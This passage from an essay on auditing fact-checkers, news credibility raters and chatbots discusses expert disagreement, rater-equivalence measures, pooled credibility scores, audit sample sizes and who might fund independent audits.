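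An auditor can also plant items with known answers, such as claims about unemployment that an official table confirms or contradicts. This measures accuracy directly, but only on clear cases, where raters do best. *FACT-AUDIT* (2025) automatically generates claims with reference answers to test AI fact-checkers. Three professional annotators checked the material, and their agreement on the quality of the reference answers was good but imperfect (0.76), so some answers are doubtful even in a key made for the test. Planting items is hardly practical for testing ratings of whole news outlets, because the auditor would have to invent an outlet with an owner and years of archives.

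Later events settle some claims. Suppose a fact-checker gives a "False" rating to a claim that the government plans to close a hospital, and a leaked memo later proves that the plan existed. This test is unusually fair because no rater controls the answer, but it is slow and covers few claims. It can also count against a verdict that was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, so the auditor should record separately whether the fact-checker could have known better.

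A fact-checker's own corrections are another record of this kind. *Beyond compliance*, by Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, examines how European fact-checkers make them. An auditor shouldn't just count corrections, because that would reward a fact-checker that never admits a mistake.

The fifth test uses a random sample of claims that the rater did not choose, such as every tenth factual statement in a parliamentary debate. It shows how the rater handles ordinary claims, including true ones. Fact-checkers can fairly object that part of their skill lies in choosing claims they can settle. A commentary from AEI, a conservative American think tank, urges them to go further and check only objectively testable claims, such as the size of the budget surplus, and to admit what nobody can know. Fact-checkers who followed this advice would be much easier to test, but they would have to ignore many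 accurate yet misleading statements.

The last test compares ratings with a signal that no rater produced. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, combined NewsGuard's scores with the browsing records of 6,890 Americans. A site's popularity was almost unrelated to its score, but sites with politically mixed audiences tended to score higher. After controlling for an audience's average politics, the correlation between audience diversity and score was 0.38 if each visitor counted once and 0.22 if each page view counted.

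This is a modest relationship, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. An earlier version of the study, *Political audience diversity and news quality* by Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues, found a simple correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth. The relationship was also nearly five times as steep for sites with mostly Republican visitors as for those with mostly Democratic ones.

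The study can't show that NewsGuard's scores are accurate, because it used those scores as its measure of quality. The same correlation would appear if NewsGuard were too harsh on strongly partisan right-wing sites. Audience diversity is more useful for choosing which outlets to re-rate. Good candidates are sites with a mixed audience and a very low score, and sites with a one-party audience and a very high score, though the second kind may be good local newspapers in one-party towns.

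### What disagreement between experts allows

Several of these tests compare a rater with human experts, who disagree with each other. If two experts give the same verdict on 70% of claims, which is about the best rate in the studies of professional fact-checkers, then a service that matches an expert 70% of the time may be as good as another expert. It would be a mistake to report that the service gets the other 30% wrong.

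But 70% is not the ceiling. Suppose every claim is either true or false, and each expert is right 82% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two such experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.70

A service that was always right would match either expert 82% of the time. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes a similar point about essay-marking software. Agreement between two human markers reflects both markers' errors, so good software can legitimately agree with either marker more closely than they agree with each other.

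The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a match rate can mislead without that assumption. Suppose an expert labels 100 claims and gets 90 right. A flawless service matches the expert on 90. Another service repeats all ten of the expert's mistakes and makes ten more of its own, so it also matches on 90 but gets only 80 right. The match rate alone can't distinguish the two services, which is one reason circular validation is so damaging.

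Credibility scores have a similar limit. A rater's consistency is the correlation between the scores it gives the same outlets on two occasions, which blind re-rating would measure. For two raters A and B:

highest expected correlation = √(consistency of A × consistency of B)

If raters A and B are both consistent at 0.8, we can't expect their scores to correlate above √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, even if they measure the same thing. Part of each score is random, and an independent rater's score can't predict that part. If B's consistency is only 0.5, the limit falls to 0.63, so a correlation of 0.6 would be close to the best possible result, even though it might look mediocre. Raters that copy each other can exceed the limit because they share even their random errors, so a correlation well above it is a reason to look for copying.

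The same formula applies to a comparison with a panel's average. A perfect rater has a consistency of 1, so if the panel's average has a consistency of 0.64, even a perfect rater would correlate with it at only 0.8. Larger panels raise this limit, but often slowly. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meanings, would have needed about 14 people per word to reach a consistency of 0.90, and 25 to 29 when the words appeared in context.

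### How many human judges a rater is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues proposed a more intuitive measure, which they first called *survey equivalence* and later *rater equivalence*. It is the number of human judges whose combined judgment would do as well as the service being tested. To calculate it, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Collect several independent human judgments of each item.
2. Set one judge aside and measure how well the service predicts that judge's ratings.
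3. Measure how well one, two, three or more of the other judges predict the same person.
4. Repeat this with different judges set aside, average the results, and find the size of panel that equals the service.

In a companion study, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had four journalists rate how misleading 368 news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

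| Who predicts | Correlation with another journalist |
|---|---|
| One journalist | 0.65 |
| Two journalists, averaged | 0.70 |
| Three journalists, averaged | 0.73 |

Suppose an AI model's ratings correlate with a journalist's at 0.69, while one journalist would score 0.65 and two would score 0.70. The model is four-fifths of the way from the first score to the second, so it is worth 1.8 journalists. A newsroom could get equally good predictions by using two journalists for 80% of the articles and one for the rest. This is much easier to interpret than 0.69, which sounds poor to readers who don't know that a professional scores 0.65.

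The study used the method on members of the public, 54 of whom rated each article. About 7.7 people who had only looked at the article were equivalent to one journalist. When people first had to search for evidence, 3.4 were equivalent to one journalist and about 15 to three. At the study's rate of $1 per researched rating, the four people needed to match one journalist would cost $4 per article.

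The measure can also show that a product is nearly useless. Resnick, Kong and colleagues applied it to a program that predicted how credible people would find 1,377 news events, and found the program equivalent to 0.48 of one person. People called the events "certainly accurate" about 80% of the time overall, and the rate was between 78% and 83% at each of the program's four confidence levels, so users could have guessed almost as well without it.

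Rater equivalence measures how well a service predicts the judgments of a particular group of people. If journalists are that group and share a mistake, a service scores higher by making the same mistake. This matters for the argument about political bias, because among people who searched for evidence, it took 2.1 liberals to match one journalist, but 5.5 conservatives. The liberals may have been better at the task, or they may have shared the journalists' politics. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these explanations. An auditor could calculate a service's rater equivalence separately against left-leaning and right-leaning judges. Buyers ought to know about a large gap, though it would not show which group was right.

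A service's score can also be inflated by what it is compared against. Suppose 60% of experts would call a certain kind of post misleading, and a service always does. The service agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, but it agrees with the majority vote of a large panel nearly 100% of the time, because the majority vote leaves out the 40% who disagree. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a service against one judge at a time and averaging the results, at least where judges can reasonably differ. They also warn against comparing a service's agreement with a whole panel to one person's agreement with another, because a panel is easier to agree with. Where a correct answer exists, they advise auditors to find it, even if only for a sample.

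### Pooled scores keep shared errors

If no single rater is reliable enough, an obvious alternative is to average many. Science Feedback, a nonprofit, does this in its Consensus Credibility Scores, which cover 24,118 web domains. It converts each source's ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a plain average. It recommends grouping the results into five bands, including "most reliable" (0.8 and above) and "generally reliable" (0.6 to 0.8).

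Like any average, the pooled rating retains the errors that its raters share. In the study by Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, the average ratings of two random groups of 18 people correlated at 0.94, so averaging had removed most of the differences between individuals. When one group was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation was 0.88, and adding more liberals or more conservatives would not have closed that gap. Lin and colleagues concede that any bias common to all their sources remains in their combined rating.

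An outlet's fame is one likely source of shared error. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that annotators without special expertise marked about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy. The researchers considered this too generous and attributed it to the outlets' popularity. Science Feedback's pool includes surveys of how much audiences trust particular outlets, so popularity may have some effect there too.

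Science Feedback has suggested giving less weight to raters who are often far from the consensus. This would help if the outliers were careless, but it could make a shared error worse. Suppose four raters give an outlet 0.9 because of its reputation, without investigating, and a fifth investigates and gives it 0.3. The average is 0.78, which is "generally reliable". If the fifth rater counts for only half as much, the average rises to 0.83 and the outlet becomes "most reliable".

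The pool is also a poor tool for checking fact-checkers. As one of its inputs, Science Feedback gives every IFCN-certified organisation the maximum score for credibility, although the IFCN awards certification mostly for good procedures. About a quarter of the domains belong to research centres, which automatically get the maximum score from one ranking. These choices don't test anyone's work, though they are reasonable for a researcher who needs a rough list of dependable sites.

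To join the pool, a list has to meet three of five criteria, which include a transparent method, stated reasons for each rating, and use by reputable sources such as peer-reviewed research. A list can therefore qualify without a transparent method, and use in peer-reviewed research is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) counted 372 papers that mention the site and found none that adequately described its ratings as one person's opinions or justified using them despite their limitations. Many researchers seem to have used the site partly because other researchers had.

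### An audit of 456 verdicts

A direct audit of one fact-checker would be better than another average. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often its verdicts are wrong and expects a rate of about 5%. The number of verdicts to check is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 is the usual value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.02, n is about 456. If the auditor draws 456 verdicts at random and finds 23 errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The draw has to be random, because a sample of verdicts people complained about would show only how many complaints were justified.

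This sample is too small for some comparisons. Two fact-checkers would have to differ by about three percentage points before we could rule out chance with the same confidence. If half the verdicts concern Republicans and half Democrats, the margin of error for each party is nearly three points, so we could easily miss a small partisan difference. We would need about 1,825 verdicts to narrow the overall margin to one point.

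At least three people should judge each claim. Most could be experienced fact-checkers from other organisations, with a specialist for technical subjects. The pool as a whole should be politically balanced. The judges would see the claim, the speaker and the date, but not the published verdict or the name of the fact-checker.

Each judge should mark every label he or she considers reasonable, such as both "Half True" and "Mostly False". A judge counts as rejecting the published verdict only if he or she did not mark it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting judgments this way in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. When they tested five AI models that rated comments for toxicity, the usual method, which forces people to choose one label, picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked.

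The auditor then has to decide how many judges must reject a verdict for it to count as an error. This choice can change the result a great deal, and a fact-checker would naturally prefer a higher threshold than its critics would. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, and each of three judges independently rejects 80% of the wrong verdicts and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. If all three must reject a verdict, the measured error rate will be about 2.7%. If two are enough, it will be about 7.1%.

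The audit should therefore publish how many verdicts received zero, one, two or three rejections. Planted claims with known answers would also help, because they show how often the judges are wrong and let the auditor adjust the estimate for those errors. A few dozen of these claims would reveal a careless judge, but a precise adjustment would take several hundred.

Some disagreements will remain. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes how to build expert-labelled tests for AI judges, offers two ways to resolve them. The designers rewrite a definition if experts keep disagreeing because it is unclear, and a larger group decides if reasonable experts differ. This is a sensible way to get a usable label, but the auditor should still publish the original split. Otherwise a verdict that the larger group rejected by six votes to five will look as bad as one that everybody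 rejected.

If a judge's time is worth €40 an hour and researching a claim takes four hours, three judges each researching 456 claims from scratch would cost nearly €220,000. A cheaper design, in which one researcher collects the evidence for each claim and three judges spend half an hour each reading it, would cost about €100,000.

The cheaper design also makes raters somewhat less independent. In the study by Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, people who read links that others had found agreed with each other more than people who searched for themselves. But large groups of these link readers predicted the journalists' ratings less well, possibly because they all relied on the same flawed evidence. An auditor could use the cheaper design for most claims and repeat a random tenth from scratch.

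For a credibility scorer, the auditor would sample ratings on single criteria, such as whether a particular outlet corrects its errors effectively, instead of whole scores. Judges can check whether an analyst applied the published rule even if they disagree about how much corrections should count.

### Closed data and changing products

An auditor needs the ratings, which the raters own. NewsGuard let Lin and colleagues publish its scores for only five of their 20 example outlets, and didn't let them publish any aggregate that included its data. They report that including NewsGuard would have made little difference to the combined rating, but readers without a licence can't check this.

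NewsGuard sells its scores, so it has a fair reason to stop researchers from publishing them, but an audit doesn't require that. A licence could let an independent auditor see everything and publish only error rates, sample sizes and a few dozen worked examples. This would do NewsGuard very little commercial harm unless the results were bad.

Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its labels but withholds the numbers behind them. According to Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues, its data feed contains only categories such as "High" or "Mostly Factual", so outsiders can't tell whether the site has applied its own formula correctly. A badly documented method can still produce good ratings, so their conclusion that researchers should stop using the site goes further than this evidence. Lin's comparison suggests that the site's broad ranking of outlets is reasonable. But researchers who use the ratings should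 at least disclose who makes them and check a sample by hand.

A developer can change a chatbot without telling anyone, so an audit that collects answers from January to March may mix two or three versions, and its result may not describe any of them. Auditors should collect all the answers within a few days, record the date and whether they used the app or the developer interface, and ask each question several times. Repeating a fixed set of questions every month would show when the product had changed. Auditors have to keep the questions secret, or the developer may train on them.

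Chatbots also leave less to audit, because they give their wrong answers in private conversations and the auditor has to generate the evidence. When a newspaper's fact-checker makes a mistake, the article remains and somebody can demand a correction. *SoK* notes that automated fact-checking systems mostly lack any step for revising a published verdict.

Finally, a test can change the behaviour it measures. Resnick and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume the environment will stay fixed after people start using a rating system. If platforms rewarded politically mixed audiences, for example, a partisan site could buy visits from the other side. Auditors can reduce this problem by varying their tests and not announcing which ones they will use.

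### Proposals and who would pay

Researchers made several proposals for testing raters in 2025 and 2026, though none amounts to a full audit:

- Altuncu and colleagues offer their collection of fact-checks as a way to assess organisations and individual fact-checkers on their past performance, a subject they describe as understudied. It could reveal unusual patterns, such as a writer who never rates anything "True". It can't show which verdicts are wrong, and few claims in it have a second fact-check for comparison.
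- Lühring and colleagues ask for more open alternatives to NewsGuard. Until those exist, they recommend that researchers use annual snapshots of its database and spot-check its labels for politics and topic.
- *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* proposes measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge, human or AI, against their labels. This is cheap and would prevent many meaningless rankings. If two experts can't agree on what "misleading" means, a model's score for detecting it is not worth publishing.

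Paying for a full audit is harder. Many fact-checkers lost revenue in 2025 and can't easily afford €100,000. A rater that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one. Foundations are a plausible source of funding. The European Media and Information Fund, for example, supported Science Feedback's pooled scores. But foundations also fund many fact-checkers and may not want proof that they backed a poor one.

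The advertisers, platforms and AI developers that license ratings are probably the best candidates to pay for an audit. Twenty of them could fund one with €5,000 each, which is little compared with the cost of relying on a bad rating. But they have their own interests. Advertisers mind a missed hoax site more than a wrongly rejected newspaper, and AI developers may be customers of a rater that also grades their chatbots. They should therefore pay into a common fund and let an independent body choose the auditor. The audit should report both missed hoax sites and wrongly rejected newspapers.

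Fact-checkers could start with a much smaller test, in which three organisations each re-check 50 randomly drawn verdicts from one of the others, in a circle so that no two judge each other. The International Fact-Checking Network already requires its signatories to document their work well enough for others to replicate it. At the same hourly rate, the re-check would cost each organisation about €8,000. If a checker found no errors in 50 verdicts, the true error rate of the organisation being checked would probably be below about 6%.
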